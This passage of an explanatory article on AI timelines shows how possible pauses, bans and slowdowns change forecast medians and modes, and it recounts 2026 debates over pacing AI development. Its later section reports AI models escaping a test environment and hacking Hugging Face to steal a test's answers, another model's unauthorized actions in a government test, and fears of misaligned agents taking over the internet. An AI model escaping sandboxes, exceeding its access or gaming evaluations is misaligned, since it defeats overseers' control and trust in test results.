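| 2 | 14.1% | 92.6% | 13.1% | 18.8% |
| 3 | 16.0% | 88.0% | 14.1% | 32.9% |
| 4 | 14.0% | 83.6% | 11.7% | 44.6% |
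| 5 | 11.0% | 79.4% | 8.7% | 53.3% |

The total passes 50% about six-tenths of the way through the fifth year, so the median is 4.6 years. By then the chance that a stop has occurred is about 21%. Rounding this to 20% and applying it from the start, as in the long-delay table, would give a median of 5.2 years and double the effect. That would be wrong because a stop in year 4 would cancel arrivals in years 1, 2 and 3.

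A five-year stop gives the same median as a permanent one, 4.6 years, because a milestone it delays cannot arrive before year 5. The two differ at later dates, because with a permanent stop the cumulative probability levels off at 77%, leaving a 23% chance that the milestone never arrives. If the yearly chance of a permanent stop were about 15%, the chance of never arriving would reach one half and there would be no median.

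Koller and colleagues use an imaginary drug trial to show that competing risks can mislead even careful readers. Without treatment, the hazard of death from the disease is twice the hazard of death from all other causes, so the disease eventually causes two-thirds of the deaths. A drug halves the hazard from the disease and leaves the other hazards unchanged. The share of patients who die of other causes then rises from a third to a half, although the drug harms nobody. Patients live longer, so more of them eventually die of something else.

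A stop is also more likely to come before the milestone if the technology is slower than expected. If every waiting time on the illustrative curve doubles, so that the median is eight years, the same 5% yearly hazard gives a 38% chance that the stop comes first, up from 23%. Wars and bans therefore matter more to a forecaster with a late technical forecast than to one with an early forecast, even if the two agree on the yearly chance of each.

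Leaving out competing risks is a common error. Koller and colleagues checked 50 studies in leading medical journals whose patients were likely to face such risks, and found that 35 mishandled them in some way. Many treated patients who died of something else as if they had merely dropped out, which makes the event under study look more likely than it is. The resulting figure describes a "virtual world where competing events do not exist". A technical forecast of transformative AI likewise leaves out events, such as a pause or a catastrophe, that could delay or prevent it.

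That virtual world is also less well defined than it sounds. Koller and colleagues point out that survival in a world without lung cancer deaths depends on how the deaths were prevented. A new chemotherapy would affect only lung cancer, but if people stopped smoking, they would also have fewer heart attacks. Similarly, "no slowdown" could mean that governments have taken no interest in AI or that they are racing to build it first, and a race would presumably bring more money and an earlier date. A forecaster should choose one of these meanings before estimating f(s).

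Data also cannot show whether the technical date and the stop are independent. As *Competing risks data in clinical oncology* explains, once one event has prevented the other, nobody can observe when the other would have happened. This calculation assumes independence because it is the simplest case.

### Slowing down without stopping

Many proposals would slow AI development without halting it. Suppose work continues at 1/k of full speed from year a onwards. A milestone that would have arrived at time T, after year a, still needs T − a years of full-speed work, and that work now takes k times as long. It arrives at

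a + k × (T − a)

If progress runs at half speed from year 1, a milestone due in year 4 has three years of work left at that point. That work takes six years, so the milestone arrives in year 7. If the slowdown is certain, a median of year 4 also moves to year 7, because the slowdown doesn't change the order of the possible dates.

Engineers use this formula to test products that last too long to test normally. They run a component under ordinary conditions for a while, then raise the temperature or voltage so it fails sooner. Dutta, Sultana and Kayal (2021), in *Statistical inference for Gumbel Type-II distribution under simple step-stress life test*, credit the idea to Goel, and to DeGroot and Goel. In their version the multiplier is usually below 1 because extra stress shortens the remaining life, whereas for a slowdown it is above 1. They also give the resulting cumulative curve, which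 is F(t) up to year a and F(a + (t − a)/k) afterwards.

A slowdown causes a delay of (k − 1) × (T − a), which grows with the amount of work left. Half speed from year 1 delays a milestone due in year 2 by one year and a milestone due in year 10 by nine. A 30% chance of this slowdown moves the median from 4.0 to 4.6 years and raises the mean by 1.6 years. A 30% chance of a fixed three-year delay, which has the same effect on a four-year arrival, moves the median to 5.1 but raises the mean by only 0.9. The slowdown barely delays early arrivals, which matter most for the median, but it greatly lengthens the right tail.

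The delay in the formula also depends on when the slowdown starts. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported on a plan under which developing superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, would take perhaps a decade instead of a year, which makes k about ten. Such a slowdown would add nine years if it began with a year of full-speed work remaining, but only nine months if it began with a month remaining.

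Most slowdowns would presumably end. If one lasts from year a to year b, companies do (b − a)/k years' worth of work in that time and lose the rest. A milestone that still hasn't arrived by year b is therefore late by

(b − a) × (1 − 1/k)

Four years at half speed delay transformative AI by two years. A complete halt, where k is infinite, delays it by the full b − a. This assumes that companies don't save up ideas or chips during the slowdown and then catch up.

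It is harder to say how much a particular policy would reduce speed. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, worked this out for computing power. They measured progress by AI's time horizon, the length of software task, in human working time, that an AI system can complete half the time. In their model the time horizon depends on the computing power used for training, multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. Efficiency in turn improves at a rate set by the computing power available for experiments. Since both the time horizon and computing power had grown exponentially from 2019 to 2025, it follows that

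growth rate of time horizon = constant × growth rate of computing power

Halving the growth rate of computing power therefore halves the growth rate of the time horizon, so the wait from that point to each later milestone doubles.

Whitfill and colleagues then applied the model to OpenAI's own spending projections, in which growth slows from about 2028. AI that can complete month-long tasks half the time arrives in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% reliability, the delay is seven years. The formula predicts this longer delay because the harder milestone has more work left when the slowdown begins.

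As a check, they compared language models of different sizes within two families, where mainly the computing power varied. The relationship was close to the one the model requires, though it flattened slightly for the largest systems, and they didn't consider the evidence decisive.

The bigger doubt concerns the assumption that experiments, not researchers, limit the improvement of algorithms. Under this assumption, AI systems can't speed up research without more computing power. That was already contestable in 2025, and it looks weaker since METR estimated in November 2026 that AI accounts for most of the recent acceleration at Anthropic. If research labour also matters and keeps growing, halving the growth of computing power slows progress by less than half. The change-of-speed formula still applies, but with a smaller k.

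### Doing the calculation

All of these calculations fit in a spreadsheet.

1. List dates in the first column, in steps of three months, for at least forty years. In the second, enter the technical forecast's chance of arrival by each date. The forecast must not already include the delay. If only the median M and 90th percentile P are available, F(t) = 1 / (1 + (M/t)^b) is a reasonable curve, with b = ln 9 / ln(P/M) and F(0) = 0. A median of 4 and a 90th percentile of 12 give b = 2, which is the curve used here. Its 10th percentile is M²/P, so a published 10th percentile shows whether the fit is any good.
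2. For a delay that starts at once, add a column with the chance from D years earlier, and take the average of the two columns with weights 1 − p and p. Enter zero for dates before D. A spreadsheet will otherwise put negative times into t² / (t² + 16) and return positive chances.
3. For a stop with a yearly hazard, take the chance of arrival in each three-month step, multiply it by the chance that no stop has begun by the middle of the step, and keep a running total. If the stop is temporary, add the blocked share back D years later.
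4. For a change of speed, replace F(t) with F(a + (t − a)/k) from year a. If the slowdown is only possible, average this column with the original one as in step 2.
5. Find the date at which the final column crosses 50%. If it never does, there is no median, and the most useful figure to report is the chance of arrival by a few chosen dates.

With the numbers used above, the sheet should give 6.0 years for a 30% chance of a five-year delay, 4.6 years for a 5% yearly hazard of a permanent stop, and 7.0 years for a slowdown to half speed that is certain to start in year 1.

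When the rules for the delay are complicated, a simulation is easier than an exact calculation. Each run draws a technical arrival date and a date on which the delay would begin. If the delay begins first, the run moves the arrival date by the amount the rules specify. Otherwise the date stays the same. The median is the middle date after sorting the results, and with 10,000 runs it will usually be within about 0.1 years of the exact answer. A run in which the milestone never arrives can have any very large number as its date.

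Halstead's August forecast gave each simulated run a 25% chance of having a six-month minimum for the time between the Automated Coder and TED-AI. The AI Futures Project model sometimes made this step extremely short, and he thought real research might have bottlenecks that the model lacked. The minimum lengthened only runs in which the step would have taken less than six months, which adding a fixed number of months to the median could not have done.

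The calculation should use the simulated dates, because their median can differ from the single date the model produces when every input is at its median, even before any delay is added. The first section's example has two stages that each last a year on average. The median length of each stage is 0.69 years, so the two medians add up to 1.4 years, but the median of the total is 1.7 years.

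## Why can the median move by years while the most likely year stays the same?

The possibility of a long delay lowers the chance of every early date by the same proportion, so the peak of the curve gets lower but stays at the same date. The median is the date with half the probability before it, so it moves later when the possible delay reduces the probability of early dates. On the illustrative curve, a 30% chance of a five-year pause moves the median from 4.0 to 6.0 years and leaves the mode, the most likely date, at 2.3 years.

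### A curve with two humps

The density of a mixture is the weighted average of the densities of its two futures. If f(t) is the density at full speed, a delay of D years with probability p gives

g(t) = (1 − p) × f(t) + p × f(t − D)

The second term is zero until year D, so for the first five years of the example the mixture is the original curve multiplied by 0.7. The delayed arrivals begin after year 5 and form a second hump.

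| Years from now | Density at full speed | Density of the mixture |
|---|---|---|
| 2.3 (first peak) | 16.2% a year | 11.4% a year |
| 5.0 (lowest point between the humps) | 9.5% a year | 6.7% a year |
| 6.0 (new median) | 7.1% a year | 8.3% a year |
| 6.6 (second peak) | 6.0% a year | 8.6% a year |
| 10.0 | 2.4% a year | 4.5% a year |

The second peak comes at 6.6 years, rather than a full five years after the first (7.3 years), because the original curve is still falling there, which shifts the peak earlier.

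For the mode to stay the same, the delay must be longer than the time to the original peak (2.3 years here), so that no delayed arrivals fall near it, and the second hump must be lower than the first. If the humps are far apart, their heights are (1 − p) and p times the original peak, so the first is higher whenever p is below 50%. If they overlap, the tail of the original curve raises the second hump, and the mode jumps there at a lower p. With a five-year delay, raising p from 40% to 41% moves the mode from 2.3 to 6.9 years but the median by only about three weeks.

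Short delays behave differently, as the results for a 30% chance show.

| Length of delay | Mode | Median |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.3 years | 4.0 years |
| 1 year | 2.7 years | 4.3 years |
| 2 years | 3.3 years | 4.7 years |
| 3 years | 4.2 years | 5.1 years |
| 4 years | 2.3 years | 5.6 years |
| 5 years | 2.3 years | 6.0 years |
| 10 years | 2.3 years | 6.3 years |

Delays of up to three years move the mode further than the median, because the delayed and undelayed arrival dates overlap and the combined distribution peaks in the overlap. Once the delay exceeds about three years and four months, the two groups of dates are far enough apart that the earlier peak is the higher one again. A possible two-year treaty therefore moves the mode, but a possible ten-year treaty does not.

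The most likely date can even move earlier while the median moves later. For example, a permanent stop with a 5% chance of beginning each year moves the median from 4.0 to 4.6 years but the most likely date from 2.3 to 2.1 years. This happens because the later a date is, the more likely it is that a stop has already begun by then.

### The smoothest story

Max Harms, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety nonprofit, made a similar argument in April 2025, soon after *AI 2027* came out. He compared the scenario to a building plan that assumes nothing will go wrong, though real projects run into trouble. His examples of trouble for AI included tariffs on chips, a war over Taiwan, a scandal involving an important chief executive and severe regulation. Some surprises, such as a breakthrough in hardware, would speed things up, but he argued that they can't save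 as much time as the worst surprises can take away. A scenario without surprises is still more likely than any other single scenario, because each particular surprise is unlikely. Harms therefore thought that in the most likely scenario humans would lose control at the end of 2027, but that the median date was probably around 2030 or 2031.

As evidence, he showed graphs of AGI forecasts from Metaculus and Manifold. Both forecasts peaked in 2027 or at the very end of it and had a median in 2031.

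The graphs have the shape Harms describes, but the surprises he points to, such as a pause or a war, can't be the only cause. A purely technical forecast also has a long right tail. On the illustrative curve, the mode and the median are 1.7 years apart without those surprises, and adding them widens the gap.

One reader objected that something goes wrong in most three-year plans, so even the most likely story should contain an obstacle. The reply was that this depends on how finely one divides the stories. If there is an 80% chance of some obstacle, split among eight different obstacles at 10% each, the story with no obstacle is still the most likely one, at 20%.

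This answers the objection for stories, but for dates the answer depends on how long the obstacles last. Suppose the smooth story ends in 2027 and the eight obstacles delay that ending by one year, two years and so on up to eight. Then 2027 has a 20% chance and each year from 2028 to 2035 has 10%, so the mode is 2027 and the median is 2030. If every obstacle causes a delay of exactly one year, 2028 has an 80% chance and is both the mode and the median. Harms's conclusion therefore depends on the delays being varied in length, or long, which is plausible for a list that runs from tariffs to a great-power war.

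### Could good luck cancel out bad luck?

Harms is right about the size of the surprises. A milestone two years away can arrive at most two years early, while a treaty could delay it by ten. But the median also depends on how likely each surprise is, and a moderate acceleration could be much more likely than a long delay.

Suppose we keep the 30% chance of a five-year pause and add a chance that progress runs at double speed from today, which halves every waiting time. The median returns to 4.0 years if the chance of double speed is 50%, leaving 20% for neither. The speed-up has to be more likely than the pause because it moves only some of the later arrivals to before year 4, while the pause moves all the earlier ones past it. The most likely arrival time falls to about 1.2 years. The speed-up can therefore cancel the pause's effect on the median, but the most likely time is then further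 from the median than in the forecast with neither.

AI that speeds up AI research is the obvious candidate for such an acceleration, and it seems to have arrived. In August 2026 Daniel Kokotajlo gave a 50% chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher before 2029, and by November he thought 2027 was likely. Lifland and colleagues used METR's estimate to calculate that the acceleration due to AI was five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. A war or a treaty could still cause a delay longer than the time saved, so this doesn't refute Harms. But it does show that a list of surprises that are mostly delays will give a median that is too late.

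Some delays also take effect too late to affect a near milestone. Harms first assumed that trouble around Taiwan would slow AI progress by September 2027. Another researcher pointed out that AI companies' computing power was growing by about 10% a month, and that a break in the supply of new chips would take many months to cause a considerable slowdown. Harms agreed and became less confident that progress would slow by then.

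### How newspapers misread *AI 2027*

The year in the title of *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) was its authors' most likely year, around 2027 or 2028 for most of them, not their median. *AI 2027* added a note about this in November 2025, when their medians had already begun to move. *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (AI Futures Project, January 2026) gives the history of the forecasts by Kokotajlo and his co-author Eli Lifland, with AGI defined as top-expert-dominating AI. The last row adds the change of about a year and a half that the AI Futures Project announced in April.

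| Forecast made | Kokotajlo's median for AGI | Lifland's median for AGI |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| Summer 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 |

If a year given without a month means the middle of that year, Kokotajlo's median moved later by about two and a half years between April 2025 and January 2026, and Lifland's by three and a half. Their most likely years moved much less. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, a podcast interview recorded in early 2026, Lifland put the most likely year at around 2028 or 2029 for both of them. Kokotajlo still gave about a 20% chance of AGI by the end of 2027. Both had become less sure that AGI would come soon, but no other year looked much more likely to them.

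Several newspapers reported a larger change. The Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*, a reprint of a Guardian story, contrasted 2027 with the early 2030s for AI that codes autonomously, and gave 2034 as the new date for superintelligence. The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’* used the same dates. Both articles correctly described 2027 as a "most likely" date, but compared it with a different kind of estimate, the output of the group's new model with every input set to its median.

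The coverage also presented the result as Kokotajlo's view, although the inputs were Lifland's. Lifland expected slower progress than Kokotajlo, so part of the apparent delay came from comparing two people's forecasts. The milestone had also changed from a superhuman coder to the slightly easier Automated Coder, which by itself would have made the new date earlier.

A reader who subtracts 2027 from 2034 gets a delay of seven years, at least twice the change in either forecaster's median for AGI and several times the change in the mode. The Independent also gave the delay as about three years, which is far closer to the change in the medians but doesn't match the dates reported with it. Comparing an earlier mode with a later median can show a delay even when the forecast hasn't changed. On the illustrative curve, someone who compares last year's mode of 2.3 years with this year's median of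 4.0 will report a slip of 1.7 years.

The forecasters are partly to blame for the confusion. The AI Futures Project admits that it did not report its old medians or its new mode very prominently. Its model's website opened with Lifland's inputs, though a note there identified them as his. The title *AI 2027* probably also contributed.

### One scenario, one headline or the whole curve

The mode suits a writer who has to pick one date for a detailed story, whereas the median can be a poor choice because it may fall between the humps. With a 40% chance of a twenty-year ban, the median on the illustrative curve is 8.9 years, but the chance of arrival in the year around that date is only about 2%. A story set then would describe a world in which AI took unusually long to arrive without a ban, or a ban ended unusually early.

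The choice of year also depends on how much work a rewrite would take. According to Astral Codex Ten, the scenario stayed in 2027 partly because changing it would have been annoying, and Lifland said on AXRP that moving the story to 2028 or 2029 would have been a lot of work.

The median is better than the mode for a single headline. It moves in response to long delays that leave the mode unchanged and, unlike the mode, it doesn't jump by more than four years when the chance of a pause rises by one percentage point. A newspaper reporting that someone has changed their mind should compare that person's old and new medians for the same milestone.

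Neither the median nor the most likely year is enough for planning. The 30% chance of a five-year pause lowers the chance of arrival within two years from 20% to 14%, so anyone who needs to be ready for an early arrival has nearly as much reason to hurry as before. It also raises the chance that arrival takes more than ten years from 14% to 21%, which matters to anyone building a power station or training doctors. Harms, commenting on *AI 2027*, believed that nobody involved was more than 95% sure of transformative AI within twenty years. He wanted some planning for slow futures, in which people would have to deal with climate change and international conflict without help from advanced AI.

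### Why the scenario was likely to look too fast

A scenario set in the most likely year will usually be too fast, because most of the probability lies after that year. On the illustrative curve, the chance of arrival by then is 25%, and a 30% chance of a five-year pause cuts it to 17.5%. The milestone would then come later than the scenario more than four times out of five, even if the forecast's probabilities were exactly right. Astral Codex Ten suggested at the time that people treat *AI 2027* as an "80th percentile fast scenario", meaning that about one future in five would be at least that fast.

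The way people write scenarios adds to the problem. On AXRP, Lifland described an extraordinary event with a 3% chance of happening each month. A writer who chooses the most likely outcome every month will always leave it out, yet it has a 60% chance of happening at least once in thirty months. He thought the team should probably have included more such events, though critics would then have called each one absurd. Not all extraordinary events cause delays, but a scenario without any leaves out the wars and scandals on Harms's list.

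Harms predicted in 2025 that people would look back on *AI 2027* as too fast, because some unlikely event it left out would have happened. For more than a year, the scenario did look too fast. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, compared its numerical predictions with what had happened and found that progress was about 65% as fast as predicted. They later raised the estimate to about 75%, and in August Lifland and colleagues gave a range of 70–90%.

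The reason he gave has less support. The shortfall came partly from the forecasters overestimating how much AI was already speeding up software research in early 2025, and no war or treaty contributed to it. By August they calculated that progress at 75% of the scenario's pace would still bring an Automated Coder in mid-2027, only a few months later than in the story. Because of the November acceleration, readers in 2028 may find *AI 2027* roughly on time, or even slow.

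## How likely is a coordinated pause or slowdown?

There is roughly a 10% chance each year of a coordinated slowdown that delays the leading AI company by six months or more, though estimates from 3% to 25% are defensible. A short halt at a single company is much more likely, and happened twice in 2026. A verified worldwide halt probably has less than a 1% chance each year.

### Five events that people call a pause

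A single company can halt some of its training at any time, but its rivals carry on, so a halt of a few weeks delays the milestone by a few weeks at most. Several leading companies could agree to slow down together, but they would have to trust one another and stay within competition law. A national government could limit the pace by law or executive order. The United States and China could agree on a limit that binds companies in both countries.

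A verified global halt is the most demanding of the five. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Barnett and Abeyta propose a halt in which a coalition led by the United States and China would restrict dangerous AI research and the scale of AI training. People could still use today's safe applications. Verification is central to the plan because the two governments don't trust each other.

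### What forecasters and traders have estimated

Kalshi, an exchange where people bet on future events, runs a market on the mildest kind of pause. Its *AIPAUSE* contract resolves to "yes" if xAI, OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind pauses the development or training of any model, or any other AI research, for safety reasons. On 3 June 2026 the price implied a 10% chance of this before 2027, according to ClearMarket's *Will any major AI company pause research for safety reasons before 2027?* (2026). Eleven weeks later OpenAI announced a halt that seems to qualify. This doesn't prove the price was wrong, since events with a 10% chance do happen. But there was little reason to trust the price, because people had traded only about $5,000 worth of the contract in total, and $4 worth in the previous day.

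Metaculus' *Will OpenAI, Google DeepMind, or Anthropic announce that they are pausing all* (2024) had stricter terms. A company had to announce that it was pausing all training runs above a certain size for safety reasons, and forecasters gave this a 2.5% chance before 2026. Users gave 12% on a Manifold copy of the question, *Will OpenAI, DeepMind, or Anthropic announce a pause on large training runs*, though the two forecasts may be from different days. The Manifold version adds that the length of the pause does not matter, so even a one-day halt of every large run would have counted. A year-long halt of a single project would not have counted, and the halts of 2026 might not have either, even with a later deadline, because both companies stopped only some of their training.

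After those halts, traders took the possibility of a pause more seriously. On 10 October, the betting exchange Polymarket showed a 40% chance that Anthropic would pause AI training by the end of the month, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Polymarket puts a 40% chance on Anthropic pausing AI training this month* (2026). The figure is hard to use because the article did not explain what would count as a pause.

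There is less evidence about the larger events. Metaculus users gave a 10% chance that at least three leading companies would issue a joint statement before 2026 committing to constrain their AI's capabilities. A statement is much easier than a slowdown, so the chance of a slowdown was presumably lower. Orrery's *The market moved* reported that Polymarket's price in July implied a 31% chance that the US government would remove public access to another Anthropic model in 2026. This shows how willing traders thought officials were to intervene, but it is not a forecast of a slowdown, because a company can keep training a model it is not allowed to sell.

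The forecasts for a treaty between the United States and China are the most useful, although they come from only a couple of dozen people and date from 2025. Metaculus' *Forecasting AI Futures* gave a 16% chance that both countries would be party to a treaty that "controls or monitors AI development" by 2030, and a 25% chance by 2035. An earlier forecast in Metaculus' *Will the US and China be party to any AI regulation treaty* was 20% by 2030. On a separate question, the chance that they would sign such a treaty was 26% by 2030 and 50% by 2040. The chance of signing may be higher partly because a country can sign a treaty and never ratify it.

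Because of the words "or monitors", a treaty under which the two governments only counted each other's data centres would satisfy both questions without slowing AI development. A verified global halt would almost certainly require a treaty that qualifies, so these forecasters should have put the chance of a halt by 2030 well below 16%.

### How the companies came to ask for a slowdown

In June 2026 Anthropic published research arguing that its Claude models already wrote most of the code in its codebase, and that the world had no tools for deliberately slowing the acceleration of AI development if it continued. Nolan (2026) calls the research an early alarm in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compared the slowness of political institutions to that of Treebeard, the talking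 tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a whole day to say hello.

The US government was nevertheless acting fairly quickly. Over June and July it used export controls to suspend Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks. It also forced OpenAI to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 after officials decided it had similar capabilities.

Then OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped from a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to steal the answers to the cybersecurity test they were taking. On 28 July more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to slow AI development deliberately, but did not ask any company to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to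 many of the signatories, told Nolan that "they don't want a pause", only the option of one later.

OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the statement. Zvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* quotes OpenAI's view that the world may need to pace AI "at some point in the future". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, spoke as if that point were closer when he told reporters the next day that he had discussed with White House officials the "need" to slow development, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

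The first pauses followed within weeks. On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had paused AI training for two weeks (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*). Around the start of September Anthropic said that it had paused training of unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents, including unauthorized actions by Mythos 5 during a British government test. Each company stopped only part of its work (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*). Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, welcomed the pauses but wanted "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier, not just ad hoc decisions".

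On 12 September Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argued that AI companies must improve their models more slowly. He gave two reasons, the growing ability of AI to build its successors and the Hugging Face attack. His plan has three steps:

1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators the same kind of access as its employees.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law requires it.
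3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed only to the evaluators. Amodei wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress", and hoped it might provide "an extra year or two" before models reach critical capabilities.

Dario Amodei's rivals responded to his call for slower AI development within a day or so. Altman promised to bring in evaluators too, and Elon Musk, who runs xAI, wrote "Dario is right". Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, thought the direction was correct but the details needed work, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic CEO urges slower AI development as Altman, Musk rally behind call*. None of them specified a limit on the speed of development. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* reasonably concludes that neither Altman nor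 Musk fully endorsed the plan.

The two governments were much less receptive. Leicht and Singer (2026) report in *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* that President Trump indicated he was not interested and that China's foreign ministry called the proposals "fearmongering". Later in September, the White House took steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting incidents. On 29 September, Trump and six technology executives, including Amodei and Musk, signed a voluntary accord on "super intelligence", Trump's new official name for AI.

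Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* lists the accord's four commitments: companies should monitor their models, have an internal team check the monitoring, hire an outside auditor and have a board committee oversee the process. None of these limits the pace of development. At the event, Trump described a race with China, saying "Whoever wins super intelligence wins," according to IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

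Trump and Xi Jinping met in China in November. The US Treasury secretary said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI, but no written statement included this. Neither leader committed to slowing AI development. In a speech at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen, Trump opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, according to VOA.

Later that month, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build the most powerful AI first. He still wants a slowdown, and now proposes a law with speed limits that would prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement.

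### How much is the companies' support worth?

The support is evidence that a slowdown has become more likely. The heads of three rival companies have publicly agreed that AI should advance more slowly, which would have been hard to imagine in 2024. *Yes, fear of self-improving AI might actually lead to a slowdown*, from the newsletter fasterplease, cites polarization in Washington, the economic benefits and competition with China as reasons why its writer had long doubted that governments would do much to delay AI. But by July even he thought a slowdown might happen.

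But the companies mostly support something weaker than a pause, and their actions have been weaker still. The halts in August and September were for repairs after specific failures. The accord and the evaluators deal with safety checks, which take some time but do not cap the rate of progress.

The evaluators may matter more in the long run. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment says that companies need tools to prove to one another that they are keeping their promises, and that the science of verification is still young. An evaluator who sees training runs every day could eventually report whether a company is exceeding an agreed limit. That would make a slowdown more feasible, though the parties would still have to agree to one.

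Competition is the largest obstacle. Axios describes the companies' position as a prisoner's dilemma, in which all of them might prefer a general slowdown, but each does better by pressing ahead whatever the others do. In late October Anthropic made public its filing to sell shares on the stock market, at a possible value of $1.5 trillion to $2 trillion, according to CNA's *Prediction market bets set the tone for Anthropic's much-awaited IPO*. Investors who pay that price will expect fast growth, which makes slowing down harder. But Altman put off OpenAI's listing until at least 2027, which suggests that commercial pressure does not determine every decision.

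METR's estimate of Anthropic's acceleration came out in November, two months after Amodei's essay. The estimate is a good reason to doubt that voluntary restraint has had much effect so far. It is not proof, since Anthropic might have moved even faster without restraint, and Amodei had warned that progress would "still seem fast".

The absence of a deal since September, by contrast, is weak evidence about how likely one is. The chance of seeing no deal in the twelve weeks after the essay would be 89% under the optimistic view, in which a deal has a 40% chance each year, and 99% under the pessimistic view, in which it has a 5% chance.

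### Incidents and political pressure

Both halts in 2026 followed incidents, and another serious incident is probably the most likely cause of a real slowdown. In September, Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar group of misaligned AI agents could take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. That would put far more pressure on governments than the hacks of 2026, none of which had caused significant damage when The Business Times reported on them.

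Some politicians already want action. In August Congressman Josh Gottheimer (2026) called for mandatory rules in *Gottheimer Supports "Pacing the Frontier" Petition, Future of Responsible AI Innovation*. On 4 September the lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws went further and called on the companies to establish a mutually agreed pacing framework immediately (New York State Assembly, 2026). In November Representative Yassamin Ansari wanted Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence. But these are only a handful of legislators, and a federal law would need Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in both houses.

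### Antitrust law and the two governments

A voluntary slowdown could break competition law, because an agreement among competitors to hold back their products resembles a cartel. The more effectively the agreement restrains output, the more likely it is to be illegal. Amodei wants limited antitrust exemptions for this reason. Altman has said that OpenAI does not need to wait for an exemption before working on safety, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). He may be right about sharing safety methods or hiring evaluators, but a joint cap on training would be harder to defend legally.

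Anton Leicht, also of the Carnegie Endowment, thinks that for a slowdown to happen, the companies must agree on a suitable pace and have a way to check compliance, and the government must allow the arrangement and enforce it against defectors. In September he thought Congress was unlikely to act in time. He also noted that some people think Trump could use antitrust law to stop the companies from coordinating. Leicht argued that if even one major developer refused to take part, the risk would be almost as high as without a slowdown.

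Trump's position matters a lot because he is due to remain in office until January 2029, and many of the technical forecasts put the first milestones before then. His administration objects to slowing American AI in general, but it suspended commercial models within weeks when it saw a security reason to do so.

An agreement with China is also difficult because Chinese officials can easily read Amodei's plan as an attempt to hold their country back. He wants the United States to negotiate with China while keeping advanced chips from it, and The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* notes that he also wants stronger protection against the theft of American models. Singer expects that Chinese officials may soften their position if Chinese companies see evidence of catastrophic risk in their own models.

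Even a successful negotiation would probably begin with an easier agreement than a speed limit on self-improving AI. Amodei considers a ban on a few obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons, the most feasible agreement. He ranks joint standards for testing models before release as harder, and a speed limit as harder still. The hotline and the unwritten understanding on military decisions are easier than any of these, so they are only weak evidence that a speed limit is coming.

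### Turning the evidence into a yearly hazard

A forecast over several years first has to become a yearly figure. If an event has probability P of happening within T years, and its yearly chance h is constant, then

h = 1 − (1 − P)^(1/T)

Forecasters gave the treaty between the United States and China a 16% chance by 2030, which implies a hazard of 3.4% a year over about five years. The 26% forecast for signing implies 5.8% a year. The hazard may not stay constant. The forecasters who gave 16% by 2030 gave 25% by 2035, which implies only 2.2% a year after 2030.

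The formula works badly for short, unusual periods. It would turn Polymarket's 40% for the last three weeks of October into a 99.99% chance over a full year. Traders were presumably reacting to conditions that October, which a forecaster should not assume will last.

The only useful record of halts at a single company is from 2026. If such halts happen r times a year on average, the chance of at least one in a year is 1 − e^(−r). OpenAI's and Anthropic's halts had much the same cause, so they could count as one event (r = 1, a 63% chance) or as two (r = 2, an 86% chance). A range of 60–90% covers both. OpenAI has since introduced monitoring that automatically pauses a system if staff cannot resolve a serious alert within 30 minutes, so very small halts may become routine.

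There is no precedent for several companies slowing down together, so it helps to break the event into steps, roughly following Leicht's conditions. Each percentage below is a judgment about the coming year and assumes the previous step has happened.

| Step | Sceptical | Middle | Optimistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| The leading companies agree on a limit | 20% | 35% | 50% |
| The law and the government let them carry it out | 40% | 55% | 70% |
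| The limit costs the leading company at least six months | 30% | 40% | 50% |
| All three | 2% | 8% | 18% |

The last step keeps the figure low because an agreement consisting mainly of audits and testing would satisfy most of what the companies have publicly endorsed, but might delay transformative AI by only a few weeks.

The US government could impose a limit through a law or executive action. A law has perhaps a 1–3% chance of passing each year while Trump opposes one. Executive action after a serious incident is somewhat more likely, at 1–5%, because the administration has shown that it can act quickly. The combined chance is about 2–8% a year.

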